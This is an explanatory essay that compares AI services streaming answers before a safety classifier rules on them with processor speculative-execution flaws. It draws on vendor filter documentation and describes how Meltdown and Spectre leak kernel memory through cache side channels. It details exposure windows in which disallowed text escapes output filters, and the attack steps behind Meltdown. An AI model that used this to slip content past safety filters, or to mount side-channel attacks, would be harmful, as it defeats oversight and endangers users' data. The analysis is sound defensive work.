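# Streaming AI answers before the safety verdict: does the comparison with speculative execution explain what leaks?

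## How an answer is streamed and screened

Chatbots and other services built on large language models often show an answer while the model is still writing it. Many also check the answer with a safety classifier, a separate program that decides whether text breaks the service's rules. If the service sends text before the classifier has finished checking it, the user can receive something the service intended to block.

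Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, includes a sample log from November 2023 in which a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service first checks the user's prompt for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and finds nothing wrong. The answer then starts to arrive in very small pieces, such as "Hey", "Jude" and a comma. Some way into the song, the service reports that the text matches protected material, and the stream ends. The report covers 991 characters, and Microsoft explains that such reports only concern text it has already sent, so the application had received that much of the song before the report arrived.

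Microsoft treats a relevant excerpt of up to 11 words from a song as acceptable and a longer one as harmful. That answer therefore became disallowed at the twelfth word of the excerpt, and a check that saw only the earlier words would have been right to pass them.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. According to IBM's *What is time to first token (TTFT)?*, the model first processes the whole prompt, then generates output tokens one by one, basing each on the prompt and the tokens before it. The developer documentation from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, includes an example in which a joke about why scientists don't trust atoms arrives in twelve pieces. "Scientists" is one piece, and the question mark and the line break after it form another.

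A safety check on a prompt can read the whole text, because the prompt is complete when it arrives. The model writes its answer one token at a time, so a check on a streamed answer has to decide from the prefix, the part written so far. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for streamed answers and starts from this difference.

By default, OpenAI's API generates the entire output and then sends it in a single response. A service can instead stream the output, sending tokens as the model produces them. Google's *How LLMs stream responses* (2025) defines a streamed response as data that the service emits "incrementally and continuously".

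### Why services stream

Services stream answers so that users can start reading sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that a model spends half a second on the prompt and then writes 50 tokens a second. A 600-token answer takes 12.5 seconds to complete, and without streaming the user sees none of it until then. Streaming shows the first word after about half a second, although the last word still arrives at 12.5 seconds.

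Engineers track this using time to first token, which is the initial wait, and inter-token latency, which is the interval between one token and the next. The chipmaker NVIDIA sells software for screening AI answers, and its *Stream Smarter and Safer* makes the same point as the arithmetic above: streaming shortens the initial wait and leaves inter-token latency largely unchanged. *Optimize streaming responses and time-to-first-token for agent interactions*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes time to first token as the dominant signal by which users judge speed. That is engineering guidance, not a user study, but it explains why developers are reluctant to add anything that delays the first words.

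The two companies define the measure slightly differently. NVIDIA measures the time until the model generates the first token, while AWS measures the time until the first output reaches the user. These two moments almost coincide when there is no filter between the model and the user. A filter that holds text back delays the second moment but not the first, and this delay is the speed lost to screening.

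### What a safety classifier takes in and returns

Services can screen the prompt with an input filter and the answer with an output filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes running both the prompt and the answer through a set of classification models. An output filter consists of a classifier and a rule for acting on its result.

OpenAI's moderation model accepts text or images and returns a true-or-false value called "flagged" for the whole input. It also returns a true-or-false value and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm, such as harassment or advice on illicit acts. Microsoft instead grades its four main categories by severity (safe, low, medium or high) and adds optional yes-or-no classifiers for other matters, including known text such as lyrics. In the "Hey Jude" log, the same 991 characters came back as safe on hate, self-harm, sexual content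 and violence but as a match on protected material, which was enough to end the stream.

Someone has to choose the score or severity at which text counts as disallowed, and a service with a high threshold will let through material that a stricter one would stop. OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful content it is refusing to provide. From here on, "verdict" means the decision to allow or disallow text once the threshold has been applied.

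Filters are also separate from the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, distinguishes three events that a user might lump together as "the AI refused". A classifier can cut off an answer mid-stream, the service can reject the input with an error before any answer begins, or the model itself can decline, in which case the refusal is an ordinary answer. Only the mid-stream cut involves an output filter.

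### Four events and four timelines

Four events matter for each piece of screened text. Generation occurs when the model produces the text, and release occurs when the text leaves the service for the user's device or application. The verdict is the classifier's decision about the text. Enforcement is whatever the service or application then does, such as withholding the text, ending the stream or removing words from the screen.

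The last two can happen separately. When NVIDIA's software finds a violation in a streamed answer, it puts an error message into the stream, but the company warns that the objectionable text may already have gone out. The developer whose application called the service is responsible for dealing with that text. Release and display can also happen separately. An application may hold the text it receives before showing it to anyone, so the "Hey Jude" log shows that the lyrics left the service, but not that anyone read them.

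A classifier can judge text only after the model generates it, but a service can release that text before or after the verdict. Screening arrangements differ mainly in this choice.

The invented model from earlier can show how much the choice matters. It starts writing after half a second, produces 50 tokens a second and writes 600 tokens. Suppose the first 100 tokens are harmless and everything from token 101 on is disallowed. Suppose also that the classifier takes 0.3 seconds to return a verdict and that, when it checks an answer in progress, it does so every 50 tokens.

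| Where the check sits | Order of events | First text reaches the user | Disallowed tokens released |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the prompt only | verdict on the prompt, generation, release | about 0.8 s, if the prompt passes | 0 if the check stops the prompt, 500 if it does not |
| On the output, blocking | generation, verdict, release, piece by piece | 1.8 s | 0 |
| On the output, asynchronous | generation, release, verdict | about 0.5 s | 65 |
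| After the whole answer | generation and release of everything, verdict | about 0.5 s | 500 |

Blocking a disallowed request at the prompt takes the least computation, because the model never generates an answer. Microsoft's service returns an error in that case. But this check covers only the request. A harmless-looking prompt can still lead to a disallowed answer, as the request for lyrics did, and if no other check follows, the user receives the whole answer.

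A blocking check must return its verdict before the text it covers leaves the service. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes one, called "synchronous mode", in which the filter collects one or more chunks of the answer and scans them before sending them on. In its example, the first 50 tokens are ready at 1.5 seconds and go out at 1.8. The next 50 go out at 2.8. Tokens 101 to 150 are ready at 3.5 seconds, but the filter returns the verdict "disallowed" at 3.8 and never sends them. The user has received 100 harmless tokens, but waited more than three times as long for the first one as the model took to produce it.

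An asynchronous check scans text as it goes out to the user, or afterwards. In AWS's version, chunks go to the user as soon as they are available while the scan runs in the background, and the filter blocks later chunks once it finds a problem. AWS says that chunks may contain inappropriate content until the scan completes. Kavumba and colleagues call this interval an "exposure window". In the example, the verdict arrives at 3.8 seconds, as it did with the blocking check. By then the user has received all 165 tokens the model has written, including 65 disallowed ones.

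The model wrote 50 of those 65 tokens while the classifier was waiting for its next piece of text to fill up, and the other 15 during the 0.3 seconds in which the classifier was working. Making the classifier faster would therefore remove less than a quarter of the exposure, and checking more often would help more. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) proposes a monitor that runs alongside the model and gives a judgment at every new token. If such a monitor recognized the problem at token 101 and also took 0.3 seconds, the exposure in the example would fall from 65 tokens to 16, made up of token 101 and the 15 that the model writes before the verdict arrives. This relies on the large assumption that a single token is enough to reveal what the passage is.

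In the last arrangement, the verdict comes only after the whole answer has been streamed. In the example, that happens at 12.8 seconds, when the user already has all 600 tokens, so the only enforcement left is to take text back or act on the user's account. Developers get this sequence if they stream an answer from OpenAI, request moderation scores with it, and show the text as it arrives, because the scores come after the full output is available.

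*From Judgment to Interference* describes most existing moderation as working on the complete output. A service can still screen an answer this way before the user sees it, by holding the text until the verdict arrives. OpenAI advises developers who request scores with a generated answer to review the results before they show the output. In the example, the user sees 500 disallowed tokens if the application shows the stream as it arrives and none if it waits, even though the classifier, the text and the verdict may be identical.

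### The question

To test whether disallowed text reaches users because it is released before the verdict, one can delay the release of each piece of text until its verdict arrives, leaving the model, the classifier and the rule for acting on verdicts unchanged. If the disallowed text no longer gets out, the order of release and verdict was the cause.

The "Hey Jude" log seems to show a leak that happened because the service streamed the lyrics before the classifier returned its result. The classifier did recognize the lyrics, so a service that waited for the result could have withheld them. Microsoft also offers developers this option.

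Waiting for the verdict would not prevent other leaks. If the classifier passes a disallowed answer as harmless, or nobody acts on a correct verdict, waiting only delays the leak. The check may also not happen at all. Microsoft states that if its filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering.

A service can wait for every verdict and still release too much, because the classifier may have seen too little of the answer. Suppose a blocking check looks at the song eight words at a time. The first eight words are within the 11-word allowance, so the check correctly passes them and the service releases them. The next eight take the excerpt over the limit, so the service holds them back, but the user already has the first half of a passage that is disallowed as a whole. This hardly matters for eight words of a song, but it might for other material.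 OpenAI warns that partial answers may be harder to evaluate, and NVIDIA notes that smaller chunks risk missing violations that run across several of them.

The proposed comparison is with processors, which had a fault that looks similar. To save time, they used speculative execution, which means doing work before knowing whether it is needed or permitted. Some processors used protected data before the permission check on it had finished. They discarded the forbidden results, but the data still left traces that an attacker could measure. If streamed answers leak for the same reason, what engineers learned from repairing processors might apply to streaming too.

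## How processors leak data despite a permission check

A processor runs a program as a series of small instructions, such as fetching a number from memory or adding two numbers. A modern processor usually starts an instruction before the previous one has finished, although programmers can write their code as if it didn't. Fetching from main memory takes much longer than adding, so a processor that waited for every fetch would spend much of its time idle.

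### Working ahead

Processors avoid much of this waiting through out-of-order execution, in which an instruction runs as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions have not finished. Suppose a program fetches a price from memory, multiplies it by a quantity, and then adds two numbers that the processor already holds. The multiplication has to wait for the price, so the processor does the addition in the meantime.

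The results still have to match those of a processor that takes one instruction at a time. *New Models for Understanding and Reasoning about Speculative Execution Attacks* (He, Hu and Lee, 2020) describes how this works. Each instruction goes into a queue, the reorder buffer, with the oldest at the head. Instructions can run in any order their inputs allow, but the processor commits a result, making it official and visible to software, only when its instruction reaches the head of the queue. If an instruction fails, for example by dividing by zero, the processor discards the work of every instruction behind it.

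Speculative execution extends this to instructions that the program may not need. For example, a program might approve a payment if the balance covers it and refuse it otherwise. While the balance is being fetched from memory, the processor cannot determine which path is correct. A branch predictor picks one based on how earlier choices turned out, and the processor starts on that path. When the balance arrives, the processor commits the work if the prediction was correct, and otherwise discards it and takes the other path. Most predictions are correct, so the processor saves time overall.

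Researchers define these terms differently. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) uses "speculative execution" only for work that follows a branch, and "out-of-order execution" for anything a processor does before it has committed all earlier instructions. The wider definition of speculation used by He and colleagues also includes cases where a processor carries on as though an instruction will not fail. Under that definition, both attacks described below exploit speculative execution.

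### What the processor does not undo

When a processor discards work, it restores its architectural state, meaning what software can see directly, such as the contents of memory and registers (the processor's own small storage slots). It does not fully restore its microarchitectural state, the internal condition of the hardware. The most important part of this state is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. If a discarded instruction fetched something from main memory, a copy stays in the cache.

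A leftover copy makes a later read of the same data faster but does not make any program's results wrong. Programs can measure how long a read takes, so an attacker can work out what is in the cache without looking inside it. This makes the cache a side channel, an unintended signal that gives away hidden data.

Most of these attacks use a cache technique called Flush+Reload. The attacker removes a piece of shared memory from the cache, lets other code run, and then times a read of that memory. The read is fast if the other code used that memory in the meantime and slow if it did not.

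On its own, this reveals which memory the other code used but not what values it handled. The code leaks a value only if it uses a location that depends on that value. For example, suppose code reads page 84 of a 256-page block when a secret number is 84, and page 85 when it is 85. Anyone who can find out which page is in the cache then also learns the number.

### Meltdown

The kernel, the core of an operating system, can read memory that ordinary programs cannot. When Lipp and colleagues described the Meltdown attack in 2018, the major operating systems kept the kernel's memory in every program's address space to make switching between program and kernel fast. On Linux and OS X, the kernel's part of that space covered all of the machine's physical memory, including every other program's data. The processor used a permission bit on each page of memory to block ordinary programs from reading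 the kernel's pages. Meltdown bypassed this check without exploiting a software bug.

The attack starts when an ordinary program tries to read one byte at a kernel address. The processor fetches the byte and also checks the permission bit. The check correctly fails, but the processor raises an exception, the signal that stops the program, only when the read instruction reaches the head of the queue and is about to commit.

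Until then, the byte is available inside the processor. The attacker has placed instructions that depend on its result directly after the forbidden read. They are already queued and run as soon as the byte arrives. Lipp and colleagues call these instructions "transient" because they run and have measurable effects but never commit.

The transient instructions use the byte to pick one page from a block of 256, one for each possible byte value. The block belongs to the attacker's own program, which is allowed to read it, and the attacker has cleared it from the cache beforehand. Reading the chosen page puts part of it in the cache. In a simplified demonstration with the value 84, Lipp and colleagues then timed reads of all 256 pages and found that only page 84 was in the cache.

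The forbidden read then reaches the head of the queue. The processor raises the exception and discards the byte, along with everything the transient instructions computed from it. The exception would normally end the program, but an attacker can arrange for the program to survive it or avoid triggering it. The program then times a read of each page, and the page that reads fastest reveals the byte's value. By repeating this for one address after another, the attacker can copy the machine's memory.

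Lipp and colleagues read memory at up to 503 KB per second, with 0.02% of the data wrong, on an Intel processor with a feature that let them suppress the exception. When they caught the exception instead, they reached 123 KB per second. At the higher rate, reading 8 GB of memory would take about four and a half hours. On one test machine, they recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser.

The attack only works if the transient instructions get the byte and use it in time. On a forbidden read, the processor zeroes the register meant to hold the byte, and if this happens first, the attacker gets a zero and has to try again. Lipp and colleagues could not extract kernel memory from the ARM and AMD processors they tested, although instructions placed after an illegal access did run on them. They suggest that a faster version might have succeeded.

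The permission check gives the right answer, and the processor discards the byte without returning it to the program. Lipp and colleagues therefore write that on the architectural level "no security problem arises". The attacker learns the byte only because the discarded work changes the cache in a way the attacker can measure. Without this side channel, the processor would still have read the byte too early, but nobody outside could have learned its value.

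An attacker could also use a side channel other than the cache. Lipp and colleagues point out that the transient instructions could keep one of the processor's arithmetic units busy while the attacker times other work on that unit. They used the cache because it is fast and gives few errors.

### Spectre

Spectre, which researchers disclosed at the same time as Meltdown, also relies on discarded work and a side channel, but it bypasses a check in a program's own code. In Spectre v1, the program checks that a requested position is within a list before reading the item there. The attacker first trains the branch predictor to predict that the check will pass, then requests a position far beyond the end of the list when the list's length is not in the cache and the comparison has to wait for it. The processor carries on as if the position were valid, reads whatever is stored there, and uses it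 in a way that leaves a trace in the cache. The processor raises no exception, because a program may read its own memory and only the program's own rule forbids this read. Lipp and colleagues note that Spectre, unlike Meltdown, requires tailoring to the victim's software, but that it affects a wider range of processors.

### The missing order

He and colleagues set out to describe both attacks with a single model. They use "authorization" for any operation that checks if an access is allowed. The hardware makes this check in Meltdown, and a line of software makes it in Spectre v1. An access is illegal if it happens before its authorization is complete.

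Their model is a graph in which each node is an operation. Five kinds matter here:

- authorization, the check itself;
- access, which reads the secret;
- use, which computes something from the secret, such as the address of a page;
- send, which changes the cache or some other hardware state according to the secret;
- receive, in which the attacker measures that change.

An arrow from one operation to another means that the first must happen before the second. The arrows never form a loop. An ordering of all the operations is valid if it respects every arrow. Two operations, *u* and *v*, are in a race if one valid ordering puts *u* before *v* and another puts *v* before *u*.

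In Meltdown, arrows run from access to use, from use to send, and from send to receive, because each step needs the result of the one before. No arrow runs from authorization to access. Leaving out the attacker's later measurement, this allows four valid orderings:

| Valid ordering | Can the secret leave a trace? |
|---|---|
| authorization, access, use, send | no |
| access, authorization, use, send | no |
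| access, use, authorization, send | no |
| access, use, send, authorization | yes |

If the authorization fails, the processor discards whatever comes after it, so the send never happens in the first three orderings. In the last ordering, the secret has already changed the cache by the time the authorization fails.

He and his colleagues prove that two operations in such a graph do not race if and only if a directed path connects them. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and it can pass through other operations.

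In one half of the proof, if there is a path from *u* to *v*, each arrow along it fixes the order of two operations. So *u* comes before *v* in every valid ordering, and the two cannot race.

For the other half, suppose no path connects *u* and *v*, and take a valid ordering in which *u* comes before *v*. Move *v* and every operation that has a path to *v* to the front, keeping them in their original order. Everything else follows in its original order, including *u*, because it has no path to *v*. This could only break an arrow from an operation left behind to one that moved, but an operation with such an arrow would itself have a path to *v* and would have moved too. The new ordering is therefore valid and puts *v* before *u*, so the two operations race.

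The theorem makes it possible to look for races without listing every ordering, which would be impractical for a real program. A standard graph search can check whether a path exists. He and colleagues propose software that would search programs for authorizations with no path to the access they should protect.

They call the missing requirement a security dependency: the authorization must be complete before the operation it protects, or there could be a security breach. Processors already respect data dependencies, in which one instruction needs another's result, and control dependencies, in which one instruction decides whether another should run. Programs would give wrong answers otherwise. But fetching a byte doesn't require the result of the permission check, so neither kind of dependency makes the fetch wait for it. The definition isn't specific to processors, so it could also apply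 to a safety verdict and the release of streamed text.

The graph needs more detail for Meltdown than for Spectre. In Spectre v1, the check and the read are separate instructions, so a programmer can put a fence, an instruction that makes later ones wait, between them. In Meltdown, a single instruction starts both, so the graph has to show the steps inside that instruction, and a programmer cannot put a fence between the check and the read.

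The theorem shows which orderings are possible but not how often each one happens. In the tests on ARM and AMD processors, instructions also ran past an illegal access, yet the attack recovered no kernel data. A missing path therefore shows where to look for a leak, but whether an attacker can exploit it depends on how long each step takes and whether a usable side channel exists.

### Putting the order back, and what it costs

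He and colleagues sort defences by which operation each one delays until authorization. The strictest strategy allows no access before authorization, for example by placing a fence between the check and the read. Under this strategy, only the first row in the table of orderings above remains possible. Lipp and colleagues considered a hardware version for Meltdown, in which every memory read waits for its permission check. They concluded that it would prevent the attack but significantly delay every read.

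In a second strategy, the processor can read the data early but withholds it from later instructions until the permission check is complete. This also permits the case in the second row of the table, which is harmless because the processor has not passed the secret on. Some designs let programmers mark the memory that holds secrets, so that the processor withholds only values from there.

The processor can also compute with the secret early, as long as it blocks every send. InvisiSpec, for example, keeps data from early reads in a separate buffer and changes the cache only after the authorization succeeds. CleanupSpec lets the cache change and undoes the change if the work turns out to be wrong. These designs rule out only the last row of the table, and only for the side channels their designers considered, so an attacker who finds another channel can still get the secret out.

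The remaining strategy disrupts the attacker's preparation without changing the order of the check and the read. He and colleagues describe clearing the branch predictor when the processor switches between programs, so that one program cannot train it to mispredict in another. A later survey, *SoK* (Hu, He and Lee, 2023), widens this into a "no setup" strategy that also includes dividing the cache between programs. This strategy does not help when the attacker can train the predictor from within the same program or security domain.

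The survey also collects the slowdowns that the designers of these defences reported, mostly from simulated processors:

| Strategy | What waits for the authorization | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| No access | reading the secret | 48% to 199% |
| No use | passing the secret to later instructions | 0.1% to 125% |
| No send | changing the cache or other measurable state | from 5% faster to 54% slower |
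| No setup | nothing, but the system clears or divides shared hardware | 0% to 16% |

Hu and colleagues warn that these figures may not be directly comparable, because the designers used different configurations. Performance overhead also varies within a single strategy, depending on how much a design protects. NDA, a "no use" design, has an overhead of 10.7% if it waits only for branches to resolve, and 125% in its most protective version. Tests of the InvarSpec speed-up technique allow a closer comparison, because they ran several existing defences on the same benchmark programs. Before the speed-up, fences had an overhead of 199%, while two "no send" designs had overheads of 46% and 18%.

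Blocking a later step slows the processor less, because it can do more while it waits for the check. Suppose the check takes 100 units of time, reading the data takes 120, computing an address from it takes 5, and a second read at that address takes 120. Without any defence, the two reads and the computation take 245 units. With "no use" or "no send" they still take 245, because the check finishes during the first read. With "no access" the first read cannot start until the check is complete, so the total rises to 345.

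The advantage mostly disappears if the data is already in the cache. If the first read takes 5 units, the total is 130 without a defence, 220 with "no send", 225 with "no use" and 230 with "no access". Hu and colleagues recommend "no use" over "no access" because it is faster, and over "no send" because it is more secure. A processor that cannot use the secret cannot send it through any channel that depends on using it.

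Making the permission check finish sooner would also reduce the delay. Lipp and colleagues proposed reserving one half of the address space for the kernel, so that the processor could tell from the address alone whether a read was allowed. They expected this to have very little effect on speed. In the meantime, operating systems adopted KAISER, which removes nearly all of the kernel's memory from the address space of ordinary programs. KAISER does not stop Spectre, but Lipp and colleagues confirmed that it stopped Meltdown from leaking kernel memory on Linux, apart from a few locations that have to stay in that address space.

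A defence also has to cover every route to the secret. He and colleagues describe a processor that makes reads from main memory wait for the check, but not reads from the cache. If a copy of the secret is already in the cache, the attack still works. A processor can also hold copies in several other buffers, and each would need its own arrow from the authorization. Holding back the use of the data may be safer as well as faster, because it works wherever the data came from.

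### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still finding such flaws, and most recent ones are variants of Spectre that defeat or avoid the protections around branch predictors. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) showed that a predictor can receive its updates in the wrong order when the processor switches between privilege levels. Intel released a fix, and AMD's processors were not affected, SecurityWeek reported. Later that year, Semiconductor Engineering (2025) covered VMScape, an attack in which a guest virtual machine reads its host's memory at 32 bytes per second on an AMD processor. In August 2026, *TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, described an attack that exploits the short gap between clearing the predictor and using it. According to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, the attack read about five bytes per second on an AMD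 system and copied its file of password data in half of the attempts, and AMD has since released a patch. Intel, in a security announcement also titled *TONTOU* (2026), reports no real-world end-to-end attack on its own processors and plans no new guidance. Also in August, SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) described attacks on a different family of processors, one of which leaked 338 bytes per second. In September, VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) described an attack that works on several manufacturers' processors, using old predictions that remain after the code they came from is gone. These rates are more than a thousand times lower than Meltdown's highest, but passwords and encryption keys are small enough to steal at such speeds.

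## What deployed services send before the verdict

In AI services, whether an answer is sent before the safety verdict is often a setting that the company describes in its developer guide, usually with a warning. Several companies let each developer choose, but the person reading the answer has no say. Processor designers, by contrast, did not intend programs to use data before the permission check had finished.

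### Services that wait by default

Microsoft and AWS both check text before sending it unless the developer chooses otherwise. In its default streaming mode, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, buffers part of the answer and runs the filter on it. It then sends that part or, if the filter flags it, returns an error instead. This repeats until the answer ends, so the text arrives in blocks instead of word by word.

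Microsoft describes the content as "fully vetted" before the user receives it, but does not give the size of the blocks. The description is accurate for each block when it is sent, but a later block can still turn an acceptable passage into a disallowed one, as in the example of the song checked eight words at a time. Developers can also turn streaming off. The service then normally returns nothing from a filtered answer, although it occasionally returns part of a long one, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*.

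The Guardrails feature of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, similarly defaults to the synchronous mode from the earlier example. In a version of its guide dated 10 January 2026, AWS credits this mode with "better accuracy" because the filter scans every chunk before the user receives it. "Accuracy" here therefore describes what reaches the user, not how well the classifier tells allowed from disallowed text.

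A developer can switch Guardrails to asynchronous mode by adding one parameter to a request, but AWS warns that masking sensitive information does not work in that mode. In synchronous mode, if a support chatbot writes a sentence containing a customer's phone number, a masking filter can replace the number with a label and send the sentence. AWS does not explain the limitation, but it probably arises because asynchronous mode sends text before checking it, and the service cannot alter digits it has already sent.

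### What Azure promises when a developer gives up waiting

With Azure's alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, text goes out token by token while the filter checks it. Microsoft says this adds no delay. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops once the filter's signal arrives, which Microsoft promises will happen within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

English text averages roughly four characters per token, so 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens. The invented model from earlier, which writes 50 tokens a second, would take five seconds to write that much. A faster model would take less time, but the user could receive the same amount of text, because Microsoft measures the delay in characters. The "Hey Jude" report covered 991 characters, close to the limit.

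The promise is only to signal violations that the filter recognizes. Microsoft leaves the developer's application to work out which text a verdict refers to and then remove that text.

This takes some bookkeeping, because the text and the verdicts arrive in separate messages. Each verdict message includes three positions, counted in characters from the start of the prompt:

- start_offset, where the stretch of text that the message covers begins;
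- end_offset, where that stretch ends;
- check_offset, the point up to which the filter has completely finished.

In one of Microsoft's sample logs, a user asks "What is color?" and the answer appears to begin at position 44. The first verdict message about the answer covers positions 44 to 198 and marks that text safe in all four harm categories. But its check_offset is still 44, which means the filter has not finished checking any of those 154 characters. Several messages can cover the same text, so a "safe" result beyond check_offset is provisional.

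The last verdict message covers positions 44 to 571, with check_offset at 506. The stream then ends with no further message for the remaining 65 characters. An application that displayed text only up to check_offset would therefore need another rule for the end of an answer, such as showing the rest if the stream finishes normally.

The asynchronous option can also change who bears a legal risk. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft agrees to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over what its AI products write, provided the customers meet its conditions. For some uses, they must keep particular filters on, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Material that the filter flags only after it has been sent may fall outside the commitment. If a chatbot streams a song's lyrics before the filter flags them, the developer may have to face the publisher's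 claim alone, even though the filter was on and recognized the song.

### From approved customers to all customers

Microsoft used to require approval for this choice. In November 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) presented the asynchronous filter as a feature for "approved, trusted customers". They had to apply, and their use had to fit a list that included summarization, search, code generation and chat. The announcement explained that the filter might let through some harmful text that the default mode would have stopped.

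In October 2024, the option was in public preview and limited to customers Microsoft had approved. Microsoft then opened it to everyone, as announced in *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters*. By December 2025, Microsoft listed streaming mode among the ordinary choices on the page where developers set up an output filter. The April 2026 version of the guide describes both modes as generally available to all customers. Changing the mode requires permission to edit the filter settings.

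The warning hardly changed in that time. In the 2026 guide, Microsoft still warns that users could see harmful text that the default mode would have caught. Microsoft used to require approval, but now it advises customers on which mode to use. It recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and for any application that cannot remove text after showing it. It suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, if the developer can redact text and has other safety controls.

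Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off, even partly, but not to release text before the filter has judged it. This difference fits the view that a late verdict is much better than none, since it can still end the stream and alert the application. But if a disallowed passage is short, the user may receive the same text with a late verdict as with none.

### A default that releases first

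In NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's screening software, a check on an answer is called an "output rail". NVIDIA's undated *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes two defaults with opposite effects. Developers who have set up output rails cannot stream until they enable streaming for them. If they try, the software returns an error with instructions to enable it or request the whole answer at once. Once they enable it, the stream_first setting defaults to True, so the user receives each chunk before the rails check it.

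With stream_first set to True, the process runs as follows:

1. The software collects tokens from the model until it has a full chunk, 200 tokens by default.
2. It sends the chunk to the user.
3. It runs the output rails on the chunk.
4. If the chunk passes, the software goes on to the next one. If not, it sends an error message and ends the stream.

Setting stream_first to False swaps the second and third steps. The software holds the chunk while the rails check it and sends it to the user only if it passes.

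In both orders, the software waits for a full chunk before it sends anything. The earlier example shows how this affects speed. The model starts after half a second and writes 50 tokens a second, everything from token 101 on is disallowed, and a check takes 0.3 seconds. We again assume that the check detects the problem in the first chunk that contains disallowed text.

| Tokens per chunk | Order | First text reaches the user | Disallowed tokens released |
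|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (default) | release first (default) | 4.5 s | 100 |
| 200 | check first | 4.8 s | 0 |
| 50 | release first | 1.5 s | 50 |
| 50 | check first | 1.8 s | 0 |

Releasing first saves only the 0.3 seconds that the check takes, while cutting the chunk from 200 tokens to 50 saves three seconds. In this example, a developer who checked first but used small chunks would show text much sooner than one who kept both defaults, and would release no disallowed tokens. However, with small chunks a 600-token answer needs twelve checks instead of three, and each check is based on less text. Releasing first saves more time when the check is slow. If a check took three seconds, checking first would delay every chunk by three seconds.

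NVIDIA's sample configurations differ in both chunk size and whether text is checked before release, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either setting. The "low-latency" sample releases 50-token chunks before checking them, while the "safety-first" sample checks 300-token chunks before releasing them. In the example, the first text would arrive after 1.5 seconds with the low-latency sample and 6.8 seconds with the safety-first sample, but chunk size accounts for five of the 5.3 seconds between them.

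The asynchronous modes on Azure and Bedrock keep sending text while a check is running, but when NeMo Guardrails releases first, it waits for each chunk to pass before sending the next. If the rails detect a violation in the chunk where it begins, the user receives at most one chunk of disallowed text, or 200 tokens by default. In the example with 50-token chunks, the exposure is 50 tokens, compared with 65 for the asynchronous check described earlier, because NeMo Guardrails holds back the 15 tokens the model writes during the check.

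By default, the rails check each chunk together with the last 50 tokens of the previous one, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400 although the second chunk contains only tokens 201 to 400. NVIDIA gives the example of a sentence that runs across two chunks, which the overlap allows the second check to cover in full. By then, the user has already received the first part of the sentence, whichever order the developer chose.

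### An order that depends on the user

OpenAI's API streaming guide leaves most of the moderation of streamed text to the developer. OpenAI warns that partial answers are harder to evaluate and notes that streaming "may have implications for approved usage". Any moderation scores the developer requests arrive after the text.

With GPT-5, however, OpenAI introduced checks to stop people from obtaining hazardous information. If a user appears to be breaking its policies, OpenAI may delay the stream while it runs additional checks. Streaming begins only if the checks pass. Otherwise, the request stops and the user receives no tokens. OpenAI calls this an "initial, lower-consequence intervention" and advises developers to show a loading spinner during the delay. It does not specify whether it checks the prompt, the answer or both.

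Two people can therefore ask the same question in the same application, and one may see the answer as the model writes it while the other waits for a verdict. Developers can help OpenAI tell users apart by attaching a safety identifier, a stable code for each person, to every request. OpenAI can then block one person instead of the developer's whole organization. It may currently restrict identifiers linked to risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

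OpenAI describes a similar check for ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a help page from around the end of July 2026. For some requests on these subjects, an extra check may run before the product returns a response. The response continues if OpenAI can provide it safely. Otherwise, the product may not return the content. A notice about the check does not mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

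For its models that pose the highest cybersecurity risk, OpenAI mostly acts on accounts, and it may suspend a customer's access to the model if their suspicious traffic passes a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can also reject individual requests from organizations with zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI does not keep their data. The error may arrive in the middle of a stream. That does not prove that any of the answer was sent first, because a stream also includes messages without text, such as a notice that the service has created the response.

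### OpenAI's tools for developers

OpenAI also publishes Guardrails, a library that shares its name with the AWS feature and lets developers add their own checks. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two ways of using it. By default, the library does not stream, and every check finishes before the application shows anything. If the developer turns streaming on, the checks on the prompt still run first, but the answer goes straight to the user while the output checks run. OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear" before a check triggers, and it stays visible until the application removes it.

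OpenAI recommends its non-streaming default for work where compliance is critical and streaming for low-risk uses where speed matters. Developers therefore have to give up either streaming or the guarantee that the answer is checked before it is sent. The defaults in Azure and Bedrock fall between these two options, sending the answer in blocks that the filter has already checked.

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for building agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps and can use other software. Its input checks can finish before the agent starts or run at the same time. OpenAI recommends running them in parallel when speed matters more than "avoiding speculative work". "Speculative" means much the same here as in processor design, because the agent starts work before the check shows whether the request is allowed. If the request fails the check, the developer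 has paid for unnecessary work, and the agent may already have taken a step it should not have.

Output checks in the same toolkit come later. OpenAI explains that in the JavaScript version, the check receives the output the agent has produced and raises an error if it finds a problem. An application that streams the agent's text would get that error after the text. If several agents work in sequence, the check runs only on the last agent's output, so a developer who shows users the work of earlier agents needs another check for it.

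### Claude's refusals in mid-stream

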